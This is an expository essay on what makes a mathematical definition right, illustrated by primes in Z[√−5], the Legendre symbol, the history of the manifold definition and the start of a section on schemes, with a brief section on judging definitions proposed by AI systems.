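# Judging whether an AI-proposed mathematical definition is the right one

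## What it means for a definition to be right

A mathematical definition fixes the meaning of a word or symbol in terms of others that already have one. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Research mathematicians write new definitions all the time, and they judge them good or bad with some confidence. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden collects examples of such judgments in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*. Joe Harris held that the progress of algebraic geometry shows in its definitions as much as in its theorems. Michael Spivak told undergraduates that Stokes' theorem, a central result of calculus, is trivial because its terms have been properly defined. On this view, the hard work went into finding the definitions, and finding them was a discovery.

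The old puzzle of what makes a definition right has become practical now that AI systems do mathematics. A proof assistant (software such as Lean, in which people write definitions and proofs as code) can check every logical step of a theorem's proof, but it can check only the form of a definition. It will accept a worthless definition as readily as the definition of a group, provided both are well formed. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a definition is the right one, and it helps to be clear about what that means.

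### Why a definition cannot be false

The standard logical account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets it out, starts with a language L that has its own rules of proof. Adding a new term by definition gives a larger language, L⁺. The definition has to meet two conditions:

- Conservativeness: if L⁺ proves a sentence of L, then L already proves it.
- Eliminability: for every sentence of L⁺ there is a sentence of L that L⁺ proves equivalent to it.

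Let "x is G" mean "x is greater than 3 and less than 10". The longer phrase can replace G wherever it appears, so the definition doesn't make any new facts about numbers provable.

A careless definition can introduce a contradiction into arithmetic. Suppose "x is G" means "x is greater than y and less than 10", with y left unspecified. Then taking y = 1 makes 5 a G, and taking y = 7 makes it not a G. Defining a function f(x) as *the* y that meets some condition also requires a proof that exactly one such y exists. But these requirements concern only a definition's form. A definition that meets them makes no claim about numbers, so it cannot be false. Carlo Cellucci calls this the stipulative conception. *Definitions in practice* (Coumans and Consoli, 2023) summarises it as the view that a definition is an abbreviation that can always be eliminated and is neither right nor wrong.

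Few people who do mathematics can treat definitions as mere abbreviations for long. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell called the definitions in *Principia Mathematica* mere "typographical conveniences", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, they also considered them "what is most important" in the book. These views are compatible because a definition that can be eliminated in principle may still be needed in practice. A modern theorem with every definition written out in full would be too long to read, and nobody would have thought of the question or the proof in that form. Although a definition cannot itself be false, the claim that it picks out the right notion to work with is a claim about the subject and can be false.

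### Faithful and fruitful

People who call a definition right may mean that it is faithful, in that it picks out the intended notion, or that it is fruitful, in that it leads to theorems, proofs and questions that were out of reach, or much harder, without it. Arguments about definitions go wrong when one side means faithful and the other means fruitful.

Checking a definition for faithfulness means looking for counterexamples. *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge* (Sereni, 2024) describes a process of repeatedly writing down conditions, looking for cases they wrongly exclude or include, and adjusting them. The definition need not match the informal concept perfectly. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair. Mathematicians accept this because the definition gives them the one property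 they want from pairs, which is that two pairs are equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal.

Theorems that are byproducts of a definition can still mislead. Suppose we define any number divided by 0 to be 0, so that division always has a value. We can then prove that two different numbers can give the same result when divided by the same number, since 1/0 = 2/0 = 0. The proof is correct, but the theorem comes from the value we chose for division by 0, and nobody learns anything about division from it.

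A definition can be faithful to the intended notion without being fruitful. Coumans and Consoli interviewed thirteen research mathematicians, one of whom gave "the space of all Lipschitz functions with constant less than 5" as an example of a definition that only abbreviates. (A Lipschitz function is one whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.) That definition captures exactly what its author meant, but it may have no use beyond the article that contains it. A newly coined symbol may have no earlier notion to be faithful to, so the only argument for it is what people can do with it. Mathematicians often cite three signs when they argue that a definition is fruitful.

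A concept is natural if it marks a real division in the subject instead of an arbitrary one. "Divisible by 2" is natural, but a property that holds only of π, certain surfaces and one exotic topological space is not, even though it is just as eliminable. Beyond such clear cases, the meaning of "natural" is contested. Coumans and Consoli list three readings from the philosopher David Corfield: the concept appears in much-studied areas of mathematics, somebody was bound to find it, or its definition depends on no choices. An outsider can often check whether a definition depends on choices, but it is much harder to check whether somebody was bound to find the concept, because there is only one history of mathematics to look at.

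Unification brings objects or theorems that people had treated separately under one notion, but it is easy to fake. Tappenden's example is a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, which anyone can produce by introducing the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn". Such a definition is gerrymandered, meaning that someone chose its clauses to produce a particular result and it has no other use. Counting the cases a definition merges therefore proves little, and one has to check whether the merged notion has properties that nobody built into it.

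Downstream payoff consists of the results that people later reach with a definition's help, especially results it was not designed for. The mathematician Asvin G. writes in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2025) that a concept that helps with only one problem is "closer to a trick". Having many consequences isn't enough either, since every theorem has endless trivial ones. Tappenden gives special weight to consequences that help answer a "why?" mathematicians are already asking. Downstream payoff is the most convincing of the signs and usually the slowest to appear. *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) treats fruitfulness as a prediction, mostly tacit, that an approach will lead to further discoveries, so a judgment that a definition is fruitful can turn out to be wrong.

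### Prime and irreducible

In the school definition, a prime is a number greater than 1 whose only factors are 1 and itself. We call this property *irreducible*. The same numbers have another property, which we call *prime*. If such a number p divides a product bc, then it divides b or c. The number 4 lacks this property, since it divides 2·6 but neither 2 nor 6.

In the ordinary integers, being prime and being irreducible are equivalent. To see that a prime p is irreducible, suppose p = bc. Then p divides b or c. If it divides b, then c must be ±1, and the other case is symmetric. Conversely, suppose p is irreducible and divides bc but not b. Then p and b have no common factors except ±1, so Euclid's algorithm gives integers u and v with pu + bv = 1. Multiplying by c gives c = puc + bcv. Since p divides both terms on the right, it divides c.

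Now enlarge the integers to Z[√−5], the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b integers. Here

6 = 2·3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

We can see what has happened by using the norm, N(a + b√−5) = a² + 5b². The norm is always a whole number, and N(xy) = N(x)N(y). Only 1 and −1 have norm 1, and these are the units, the numbers with an inverse in the system.

*2 is irreducible.* Its norm is 4, so if 2 = xy with neither factor a unit, then x and y both have norm 2. But a² + 5b² = 2 has no integer solutions, because b = 0 would need a² = 2 and any other b makes the sum at least 5.

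In Z[√−5], 2 is not prime. It divides 6, which is the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, but it divides neither factor, because each has norm 6 and the norm of 2 is 4, which does not divide 6.

No element has norm 3 either, so the same reasoning shows that 3, 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 are irreducible, and 6 has two essentially different factorisations into irreducibles. The earlier proof breaks at the step that writes 1 as a combination of two numbers with no common factor. The numbers 2 and 1 + √−5 have no common factor except ±1, yet no combination 2u + (1 + √−5)v equals 1, because every such combination has the form a + b√−5 with a and b both even or both odd.

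Algebraic number theorists kept both notions and gave the word "prime" to the one about products, which requires that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors. Tappenden's reason is that the most significant facts about primes turn out to depend on this property. For example, to prove that an integer has only one prime factorisation, one compares two factorisations and uses the property to show that any prime in the first must divide one of the primes in the second.

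The same property carries over to the wider theory. Richard Dedekind restored unique factorisation by working with ideals, which are sets of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the system. In the modern definition, an ideal is prime if it is not the whole system and if, whenever it contains a product bc, it contains b or c. In Z[√−5], let P be the ideal of all combinations of 2 and 1 + √−5, let Q be that of 3 and 1 + √−5, and let Q′ be that of 3 and 1 − √−5. All three are prime. The multiples of 2 form P·P, those of 3 form Q·Q′, those of 1 + √−5 form P·Q, and those of 1 − √−5 form P·Q′. Both factorisations of 6 therefore give the same product of prime ideals, P·P·Q·Q′, grouped differently, so factorisation is unique again.

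It would be odd to call this just a change in how a word is used. Tappenden compares it with kinetic energy, which physicists took to be ½mv² by definition until relativity gave them reason to think otherwise. The change was an advance in knowledge, and that matters more than whether we say the meaning changed or opinions about the thing changed.

One of the mathematicians whom Coumans and Consoli interviewed, however, prefers the school definition for natural numbers, because one can check it by listing a number's divisors, whereas the other definition quantifies over infinitely many products. She loses nothing by this, since the two definitions pick out the same natural numbers. Tappenden himself makes the choice relative to algebraic number theory, so "right" here means right for a particular purpose.

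### The Legendre symbol

Both candidates for "prime" are short and clean. The symbol that Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced in the late eighteenth century looks much less promising. For an odd prime p and an integer n, the symbol (n/p), which is not a fraction, has the value

- 1 if p does not divide n and some square leaves the same remainder as n on division by p,
- −1 if no square does,
- 0 if p divides n.

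Let p = 7. The squares of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7. So (2/7) = 1, because 2 is on the list, and (3/7) = −1, because 3 is not. Euler proved a theorem that gives a second way to check. CTNT's *Background on Quadratic Reciprocity* (2024) works through it with tables. By this theorem, (n/p) is 1 if n^((p − 1)/2) is one more than a multiple of p, and −1 if it is one less. Here 2³ = 8 is one more than 7, and 3³ = 27 is one less than 28.

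The symbol earns its keep in the law of quadratic reciprocity, which relates the question "is p a square modulo q?" to the question "is q a square modulo p?" In words the law needs two cases. If at least one of the odd primes p and q leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the two questions have the same answer; if both leave remainder 3, they have opposite answers. With the symbol it takes one line:

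(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, which both leave remainder 3 on division by 4, the answers should differ, and they do. Since 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and 1 is a square, (7/3) = 1, while (3/7) = −1. The product is −1. The right-hand side is also −1, because the exponent is 2·6/4 = 3.

The law of quadratic reciprocity surprises people who know a lot of number theory. D'Alessandro explains in *Proving Quadratic Reciprocity* that, by the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainder modulo one prime gives no information about its remainder modulo another, so nobody would expect squares modulo p to be related to squares modulo q.

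Tappenden argues against the view that the symbol is a bookkeeping device rather than a discovery, after stating that view in its strongest form, including the charge that the symbol is "a hack". The case for the view is easy to make. The law fits on one line because the definition already includes the separate cases. The symbol also shortens proofs. Gauss's first proof of reciprocity had eight cases, and Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to reduce them to two. But a sceptic can say that this helps only because human patience is limited.

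The Legendre symbol repeats with period p and respects multiplication, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). If its value at non-squares were 0 instead of −1, it would still separate squares from non-squares, but it would no longer respect multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 5 are non-squares, but their product 15 leaves remainder 1, which is a square. The symbol's value at 15 is therefore 1, which equals (−1)(−1) but not 0·0. The symbol is also the only function on the non-zero remainders that respects multiplication and takes both 1 and −1 as values, and no others. Any such function sends every square to 1, because 1² and (−1)² are both 1. It must also take the value −1 on exactly half the remainders, and these must be the non-squares, since they make up exactly half. This describes the symbol without listing cases, and a careful reader in 1800 could have worked it out.

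Tappenden's main argument rests on what came later. Mathematicians looked for similar laws for cubes, fourth powers and so on, David Hilbert put the most general such law on his famous list of problems, and the solution was Artin's reciprocity law. At its centre is a function called the Artin symbol. To get back to the quadratic case, let q* be q or −q, whichever leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and add √q* to the rational numbers. The resulting field has two symmetries. One leaves everything alone, and the other swaps √q* with −√q*. For an odd prime p other than q, the Artin symbol is the symmetry that agrees, up to multiples of p, with raising to the pth power. Now

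(√q*)^p = (q*)^((p−1)/2) · √q*,

and by Euler's theorem the factor in front amounts to (q*/p). So the Artin symbol leaves √q* alone when (q*/p) = 1 and swaps it when (q*/p) = −1. The Legendre symbol has reappeared, and nobody put it there. Tappenden concludes that, relative to this theory, the "real definition" of the Legendre symbol is as a special case of the Artin symbol, and that the list of cases is only how people first met it.

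One can object that any function is a special case of some invented generalisation. Tappenden agrees, but replies that most such generalisations are of no interest, whereas this one links the arithmetic of primes to the division of the circle, quadratic forms and elliptic functions. That seems a fair answer, but it depends on a shared sense of what is interesting and what explains what. D'Alessandro reports that number theorists disagree about which proof explains reciprocity. Some favour an elementary proof that counts points in a grid, and others favour one from algebraic number theory. Someone who favours the elementary proof has less reason to be impressed by the Artin symbol. Audrey Yap, whose comparison Coumans and Consoli cite, found Legendre's symbol highly fruitful for proving reciprocity but Gauss's notation for congruences more widely useful.

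Legendre's proof of reciprocity had gaps, some of them circular, and he kept publishing it after Gauss and others had pointed them out. Those gaps did not make his symbol a worse definition. Well over a century passed between the introduction of the symbol and Artin's reciprocity law.

### Whether the judgement can be wrong

Tappenden argues that whether a definition is natural is itself a mathematical question, and that answering it takes work. The Legendre symbol shows that one cannot read the answer off the form of the definition. Even very good mathematicians can therefore get it wrong. When mathematicians add a new number α to the rationals, they need to say which numbers in the larger system count as its integers. Gauss and Ernst Kummer used the obvious definition, the numbers one can build from α and the ordinary integers by adding and multiplying, which worked in the cases they studied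 but fails in general. With α = √5, it leaves out (1 + √5)/2, which is a root of x² − x − 1 and behaves like an integer in every way that matters. In 1871, Dedekind gave the definition that mathematicians still use.

The conventionalist replies that none of this goes beyond convenience. Some definitions suit mathematicians' purposes and limits, and calling one "natural" is just a way of praising it. Some evidence supports this view. Coumans and Consoli's interviewees talk about choosing definitions to make an article a good story, and one attributes her concept's success partly to its well-chosen name. Sereni allows that cognitive, sociological and pragmatic factors may influence which definition people find natural.

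Tappenden answers that reasons this detailed are the same kind that scientists give for their classifications, so anyone who dismisses them in mathematics should also dismiss them in physics and chemistry. His earlier *Proof Style and Understanding* compares the dismissal to a global scepticism about why even our best theories should be true. He acknowledges that he has no argument against someone who would dismiss such reasons in the sciences too.

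Conventionalism is still defensible on part of this question, but not all of it. It is a theorem that factorisation into irreducibles is not unique in Z[√−5]. But whether unique factorisation matters enough to decide what "prime" should mean is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and a mathematician with other purposes, or a different kind of reasoner, might judge differently. Asvin G. argues that human mathematics relies heavily on concepts because people are bad at long computations, and that a reasoner with different limits might accept more computation and fewer concepts.

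### When the proposer is a machine

Until now, the people who judge definitions have been much like the people who propose them, and much of the judging has relied on that similarity. Readers spend months on a strange definition because its author has been right before. They trained on the same examples as the author and wonder about the same open questions, so they can tell whether the new notion bears on anything. Authors and readers also talk to each other. One of Coumans and Consoli's interviewees wrote a definition because of a referee's remarks on a lemma. Another learned at a conference that her audience had ignored her definition and was relying on its own idea of the word.

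These supports fail when the machine is a better mathematician than its judges. Judges who cannot follow its past work will find its record of success hard to assess. If the machine easily computes what people find hard, its criteria for a worthwhile notion may differ from theirs, and a definition that baffles them could be very good or worthless. It can also produce definitions, and theorems that use them, far faster than a community can discuss them. If it chooses the theorems itself, a long list of them is weak evidence that a definition is useful. The judges must then rely on what they can check themselves. In Z[√−5], that takes a few lines of arithmetic. For the Legendre symbol, mathematicians could check the multiplication rule from the start, but the Artin law took generations.

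## Manifolds: eighty years to settle a definition

The Legendre symbol had an exact definition from the start, but the theory that justified it came more than a century later. Mathematicians, by contrast, proved theorems about manifolds for decades before anyone could say exactly what a manifold was. Roughly, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points but may have a different shape as a whole. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional example, since a flat map can cover any small region but no single flat map can cover the whole globe without tearing it somewhere.

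### From Riemann's lecture to Poincaré's two constructions

Bernhard Riemann presented the idea in a lecture at Göttingen in 1854. The lecture, which William Clifford translated as *Riemann's Bases of Geometry*, starts from any notion that "admits of different specialisations". If one can pass continuously from one specialisation to another, they are the points of a continuous manifold. Positions in space are one example and colours are another. The manifold has n dimensions if n numbers fix the position of a point in it. Riemann added that some manifolds need infinitely many numbers, for instance the possible shapes of a solid figure.

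Ohshika calls this description "rather literary" and finds no rigorous definition in it. Riemann could hardly have given one. Scholz (1999) explains in *The Concept of Manifold, 1850-1950* that mathematics had no language for such a general concept at the time, so Riemann borrowed from the philosophy of J. F. Herbart. He never told his listeners that switching from one system of n numbers to another should be differentiable, with a differentiable inverse, though careful listeners could infer it.

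The easiest way to make the idea exact was to narrow it. Around 1870, Eugenio Beltrami, Hermann von Helmholtz and Felix Klein treated a manifold as the part of Rⁿ (the space of lists of n real numbers) that satisfies certain inequalities. This is precise, but it hides the contrast Riemann cared about between a space's simplicity near each point and its complexity as a whole.

Henri Poincaré gave two better constructions in 1895. The first takes the solutions in Rⁿ of p equations F₁ = 0, …, Fₚ = 0, and perhaps some inequalities, and requires the gradients of the p functions to be linearly independent at every solution. The result has n − p dimensions. The single equation x² + y² + z² = 1, for example, gives the ordinary sphere. The second assembles a manifold from overlapping patches. Each patch has its own coordinates, and on an overlap each set of coordinates is a smooth function of the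 other.

Poincaré showed that everything the first construction produces also comes from the second. The converse fails, and his counterexample was the Möbius band, made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half twist. No equation F = 0 whose gradient never vanishes can cut the band out of ordinary space. The gradient would point away from the band and vary continuously along it, which would give the band two sides, and it has only one. Poincaré therefore knew that his two definitions covered different objects. He went on using whichever suited the problem, and later added others, such as gluing polyhedra together along their faces.

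### Five definitions and a missing axiom

David Hilbert proposed axioms for the two-dimensional case in 1902. Each point of his plane has neighbourhoods that correspond to regions of the ordinary coordinate plane, and any two points lie together in some neighbourhood. Hilbert thought he had precisely defined what Riemann meant, a claim Scholz considers rash.

In his 1913 book on Riemann surfaces, Hermann Weyl dropped the axiom about pairs of points because he wanted a definition that refers only to the area close to each point. But that axiom had also guaranteed that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. If two points share a neighbourhood, one can draw small separate discs around the corresponding points of the coordinate plane, and these discs give the original points separate neighbourhoods. Weyl's remaining axioms did not guarantee this, and in 1914 Felix Hausdorff pointed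 out that a separate axiom was needed. Hilbert had not stated the condition either, as McCleary observes in *History of fibre spaces*, but Scholz notes that Hilbert's other axioms imply it. Weyl left the gap in his second edition, in 1923. He had accepted Hausdorff's point by the mid-1920s but corrected the definition only in the third edition, in 1955.

Other mathematicians distrusted infinite sets of points and wanted to build manifolds from cells, as one builds a polyhedron from its faces. Heinrich Tietze took this route in 1908. He needed to say when the cells around a given corner fit together as they would in flat space, and for twenty years nobody found a criterion that was both correct and usable. In 1928 Leopold Vietoris gave up looking for one. He wanted to save Poincaré's duality theorem, which says that a closed, orientable n-manifold has as many independent k-dimensional holes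 as (n − k)-dimensional ones. The theorem's proof had a gap, so he weakened the condition on corners until the proof went through, and said that he was doing so. Scholz sees this as a conscious case of what the philosopher Imre Lakatos described, in which a flaw in a proof leads mathematicians to change a definition. The new definition looks contrived to save the theorem, but topologists still have uses for the class of spaces it describes.

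By 1930 Bartel van der Waerden had counted five definitions of a topological manifold, and he called the subject a "battlefield of different methods". Oswald Veblen and J. H. C. Whitehead gave the axiomatic definition its modern form in 1931 and 1932. They first fix which changes of coordinates to allow (all continuous ones, say, or only the differentiable ones) and then require a manifold's coordinate systems to be related by changes of that kind. Scholz credits their book with standardising differential geometry, because tangent vectors, metrics and the rest of the subject followed from the axioms with full precision. Kendig (2013) instead credits Hassler Whitney with today's definition of a differentiable manifold.

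### The modern definition, clause by clause

A smooth n-manifold is a set M with a topology (a specification of which subsets count as open) and a collection of charts, subject to four conditions:

- Charts: each chart φ matches an open subset of M with an open subset of Rⁿ, one to one and continuously in both directions. Every point of M lies in at least one chart.
- Transition maps: where two charts φ and ψ overlap, the map ψ∘φ⁻¹, which converts the first chart's coordinates into the second's, is smooth (one can differentiate it any number of times), and so is its inverse.
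- Hausdorff condition: any two different points lie in open sets that do not overlap.
- Second countability: there is a countable list of open sets such that every open set is a union of sets on the list.

Charts are like the pages of an atlas, and transition maps match places on one page to places on another. Because the transition maps are smooth, a function differentiable in one chart's coordinates is differentiable in any other's, which makes it possible to do calculus on M.

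The Hausdorff condition excludes spaces such as the line with two origins. Gluing each non-zero number t in one copy of the real line to 1/t in a second copy makes a circle, in which the second copy's 0 fills the gap at the first copy's infinity. The transition map t ↦ 1/t is smooth away from 0. Gluing t to t instead makes the line with two origins, because the two zeros remain separate while every other point merges with its counterpart. The transition map is even simpler, and the first two conditions still hold. But any open set around either origin contains all sufficiently small non-zero numbers, so an open set around one always overlaps an open set around the other, and the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to both.

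Second countability excludes spaces that are too big. An ordinary half-line consists of copies of the interval [0, 1), one for each natural number, laid end to end. A long ray has one copy for each countable ordinal instead. These ordinals continue the natural numbers past infinity. There are uncountably many of them, but each has only countably many before it. Any initial stretch of the long ray is therefore like an ordinary interval, and charts exist everywhere beyond the starting point. Two long rays joined at their starting points form the long line, which is Hausdorff and has smooth transition maps if one chooses the charts well. But it contains uncountably many separate open intervals, one inside each copy. Any collection of open sets from which one could build every open set would need a different member inside each of these intervals, so it cannot be countable.

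Both spaces have too few continuous real-valued functions. Every such function takes the same value at the two origins, and every such function on a long ray is constant from some point on. Scholz reads Riemann's lecture as saying that the notion of a manifold would have mathematical value only if manifolds had a rich supply of functions. The two technical clauses guarantee that supply across the whole manifold.

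Not everyone wants both conditions all the time. Bestvina (2005), in *Differentiable manifolds*, assumes them by convention and says "non-Hausdorff manifold" when he needs the wider class. His example divides the plane into curves and shrinks each one to a point. U-shaped curves fill a vertical strip, with arms that climb towards its two edges, and vertical lines fill the rest of the plane, including the edges. The U-shaped curves approach both edges as they slide down the strip, so the points that represent the two edges cannot have disjoint neighbourhoods.

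### Whitney's theorem

*Differentiable Manifolds* (Whitney, 1936) compared two definitions of a differentiable manifold that were then in general use. The intrinsic definition uses charts and requires no surrounding space. The extrinsic definition takes a manifold to be a subset of some R^N in which, near each point, some of the coordinates are differentiable functions of the others. Whitney proved that the intrinsic definition is "no more general" than the extrinsic one. In today's terms, every smooth n-manifold can be placed in R^(2n+1) without creases or self-crossings. The converse is easy, because the coordinates that determine the others give the subset its charts, and every subset of R^N is Hausdorff and second countable.

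The proof is short when M is compact, because finitely many charts φ₁, …, φₖ then cover it. For each chart, we choose a smooth function ρᵢ that equals 1 on a smaller open set inside the chart and falls to 0 before the chart's edge, with the smaller sets still covering M. We then map each point x to the list of all the numbers ρᵢ(x) and vectors ρᵢ(x)φᵢ(x), both set to 0 outside the ith chart. Suppose x and y have the same list. Some ρᵢ(x) equals 1, so ρᵢ(y) = 1 too. Both points therefore lie in the ith chart and φᵢ(x) = φᵢ(y), so x and y are the same point. The image also has no creases, because every point lies in one of the smaller sets, where the list includes the coordinates φᵢ themselves.

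This places M in R^N with N = k(n + 1), which may be very large. To reduce N, we can project M along some direction onto a space with one dimension fewer. The result is still an embedding unless the direction is parallel to a line joining two points of M or to a tangent. Pairs of points form a family of dimension 2n, tangent directions one of dimension 2n − 1, and all directions in R^N one of dimension N − 1. So as long as N − 1 is greater than 2n, some direction avoids both problems, and we can keep projecting until N = 2n + 1.

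The theorem needs both technical clauses, because neither the line with two origins nor the long line embeds in any R^N. On the line with two origins, no continuous function is 1 near the first origin and 0 at the second, so the required ρᵢ does not exist. For noncompact manifolds, the argument needs a countable collection of charts. Veblen and Whitehead had no countability axiom, so the long line was a manifold by their definition and the two notions did not yet match.

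The theorem counts as evidence because an arbitrary definition would be unlikely to agree with one reached from a different starting point. Topologists probably did not choose the two clauses to make the theorem hold. Hausdorff introduced his condition for topological spaces in general, and Hellmuth Kneser had already adopted both conditions in 1926, ten years before Whitney's paper, in an article that did not discuss differentiability.

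Still, the two definitions were not fully independent, because both descend from Poincaré's constructions, and the extrinsic one had changed since then. Poincaré's equations had to describe the whole manifold at once, while Whitney's version needs a description only near each point, which lets it include the Möbius band. Two definitions can also agree on a notion that nobody needs. So Whitney's theorem is good evidence that the definition is faithful, but only what geometers did with the definition could show that it is fruitful.

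The approach through cells was also partly reconciled with the differentiable one. Stewart Cairns proved in 1934 that every differentiable manifold can be built by gluing simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues), and Whitehead proved in 1940 that there is essentially one way to do it. But in 1960 Michel Kervaire built a ten-dimensional manifold from simplices that has no smooth structure, so Scholz's conclusion that the two approaches were coextensive for differentiable manifolds by 1940 is a little too strong.

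### Exotic spheres

Two manifolds are homeomorphic if some one-to-one matching between them is continuous in both directions, and diffeomorphic if some matching is smooth in both directions. Poincaré used the word "homeomorphism" for the smooth matching and gave no sign that the difference might matter. According to Moore (2007), mathematicians took decades to clearly distinguish these and related kinds of map.

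In 1956 John Milnor found manifolds that are homeomorphic to the ordinary 7-sphere (the points at distance 1 from the origin in R⁸) but not diffeomorphic to it. Each of them is the boundary of a smooth eight-dimensional manifold W. If the boundary were diffeomorphic to the ordinary sphere, one could glue a smooth ball onto W and get a closed smooth manifold. Friedrich Hirzebruch had proved that three whole numbers belonging to any such manifold, its signature σ and its Pontryagin numbers p₁² and p₂, satisfy

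45σ = 7p₂ − p₁².

For one of Milnor's examples, σ = 1 and p₁² = 36, so p₂ would have to be 81/7. That is not a whole number, so the boundary is an exotic sphere.

Kervaire and Milnor's later classification led to the full count. If we distinguish mirror images, the 7-sphere has exactly 28 smooth structures, including the ordinary one; if we don't, it has 15. Egbert Brieskorn found equations for all of them. For each k from 1 to 28, take the lists of five complex numbers that satisfy

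z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄³ + z₅^(6k−1) = 0 and |z₁|² + … + |z₅|² = 1.

Each k gives a different one of the 28. They are solution sets of the kind Poincaré described in his first construction of 1895, so that construction already included exotic spheres.

Topological and smooth manifolds have been different subjects since then. Robion Kirby and Laurence Siebenmann showed around 1969 that some topological manifolds cannot be built by gluing simplices in the well-behaved way that smooth ones can, which made a third subject. In the 1980s, Michael Freedman and Simon Donaldson showed that some four-dimensional topological manifolds have no smooth structure, and that R⁴ itself has unexpected ones. Each subject now has its own right definition of a manifold. Veblen and Whitehead's axioms held up well because they left open which changes of coordinates to allow, and so allowed for the distinction 25 years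 before Milnor showed how much it mattered.

### What a judge in 1900 could have checked

Someone judging the notion of a manifold in 1900 had good reason to think it fruitful. Riemann's surfaces had changed the theory of complex functions, Poincaré had used manifolds to study differential equations, and Émile Picard had used related ideas to study algebraic surfaces. These were separate fields, and nobody had designed the notion for all of them.

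Choosing the right definition was harder. The judge could have found that Poincaré's two constructions disagree about the Möbius band, since the argument was in his paper. Critics could also test his theorems on examples, as Poul Heegaard did in 1898. Heegaard found that the duality theorem conflicted with Poincaré's way of counting holes, and Poincaré then revised how he counted them. But the line with two origins could not serve as a counterexample until there was a definition exact enough to admit it, and Weyl's was the first. Hausdorff identified the missing condition about a year after Weyl published his definition.

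Even the number of dimensions was uncertain. Georg Cantor had matched the points of a line one to one with those of a plane, and Giuseppe Peano had drawn a continuous curve that fills a square. Until L. E. J. Brouwer did so in 1911, nobody had proved in general that a space with continuous charts into Rⁿ could not also have continuous charts into Rᵐ for a different m. For smooth charts, the judge could have checked with linear algebra that the dimension is unique, because the derivative of a transition map is an invertible matrix and therefore square. A careful outsider could have found this reason to prefer the smooth definition in 1900.

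The judge had no way to see that the notion of a manifold would split into topological and smooth versions. Nearly all the examples that anyone understood well in 1900 were curves, surfaces and three-dimensional spaces, and in those dimensions every topological manifold has exactly one smooth structure, up to diffeomorphism.

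## Schemes: a definition that took years to prove its worth

Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations describe. They got their modern notion of space, the scheme, by dropping conditions and allowing strange spaces, whereas topologists settled the definition of a manifold partly by adding conditions to exclude them. Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry on schemes, starting in the late 1950s. The most famous success of schemes came in 1974, but leading geometers had accepted the definition more than ten years earlier, so something else must have persuaded them.

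### Weil's problem

Take the equation y² = x³ − x and work modulo 5, so that x and y can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are seven solutions, and geometers add a point at infinity, which makes eight. The numbers modulo 5 form a field (a system in which one can divide by anything except 0), and it sits inside larger finite fields with 25, 125, 625 and so on elements. Let N_s be the number of solutions in the field with 5^s elements, again with the point at infinity. Then

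N_s = 1 + 5^s − (b^s + c^s), where b = −1 + 2i and c = −1 − 2i.

For s = 1 this gives 8, and for s = 2 it gives 32 without any counting. Both b and c have absolute value √5. The complex solutions of the same equation form the surface of a doughnut, whose Betti numbers (the numbers of independent holes in dimensions 0, 1 and 2) are 1, 2 and 1. The formula for N_s also has one term of size 1, two of size (√5)^s and one of size 5^s.

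In *Numbers of Solutions of Equations in Finite Fields* (1949), Weil conjectured that something similar happens for every smooth projective variety, which is a shape without corners or missing points at infinity. If the variety has dimension n and the field has q elements, N_s should be the result of adding and subtracting the sth powers of fixed numbers. Replacing each number a by qⁿ/a should only reorder them. Each should have absolute value q^(k/2) for some whole number k from 0 to 2n, the part of the conjecture called the Riemann hypothesis. The number of them with a given k should equal the kth Betti number of the corresponding complex shape.

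Weil knew all this was true for curves. In higher dimensions he had some examples, such as the variety whose points are the lines in three-dimensional projective space. Over a field with q elements there are q⁴ + q³ + 2q² + q + 1 such lines, and over the complex numbers the variety's Betti numbers in even dimensions are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1.

There was also a promising way to prove it. Raising every coordinate to the qth power fixes exactly the points whose coordinates lie in the field with q elements, and topologists can use a theorem of Solomon Lefschetz to count the fixed points of a map from its effect on holes. With such a theorem for Weil's spaces, the remaining work would have been easy. McLarty (2003), in *The Rising Sea*, compares much of it to a pair of graduate exercises in linear algebra. But Weil's spaces have finitely or countably many points and nothing a topologist would recognise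 as a hole, and nobody had even defined the spaces precisely.

### The rival foundations

Weil's own foundations, in his 1946 book, started from a field k and a much larger field K containing it. He treated certain lists of elements of K as "generic points", which stand for a typical point of a variety and can be specialised to particular ones. The definition takes several chapters. It also starts from a field, although Weil wanted geometry over the integers, where one equation would give one space and its reductions modulo 2, 3 or 5 would be parts of that space.

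Oscar Zariski, at Harvard, wanted to use the algebra of rings to make the work of the Italian geometers rigorous, and wrote foundations that he never published. His student David Mumford recalls in *My Introduction to Schemes and Functors* (2009) that neither system had a "feeling of inevitability" or was ever widely used.

Two more candidates appeared in Paris. In 1955 Jean-Pierre Serre defined a variety as a space with a sheaf, a rule that gives each open region a ring of functions, so that functions that agree on overlaps combine into exactly one function. This made it easy to glue pieces together and gave a good theory of cohomology (the algebra that measures holes). Grothendieck said that Serre's paper had "the principle of the right definition". But Serre's varieties were still defined over an algebraically closed field, and over a field of characteristic p, where p copies of 1 add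 up to 0, his cohomology could count fixed points only modulo p. Claude Chevalley and Masayoshi Nagata had a theory of "schemes", which Pierre Cartier presented in 1956 along with a variant of his own. This theory was close to the later one, but it was also limited to rings over a field.

The word *schéma* was therefore in use in Paris before it had an agreed meaning. It meant, more or less, whatever would turn out to be the best replacement for Weil's foundations. This was an example of the search for a right definition that Tappenden describes.

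### Turning a ring into a space

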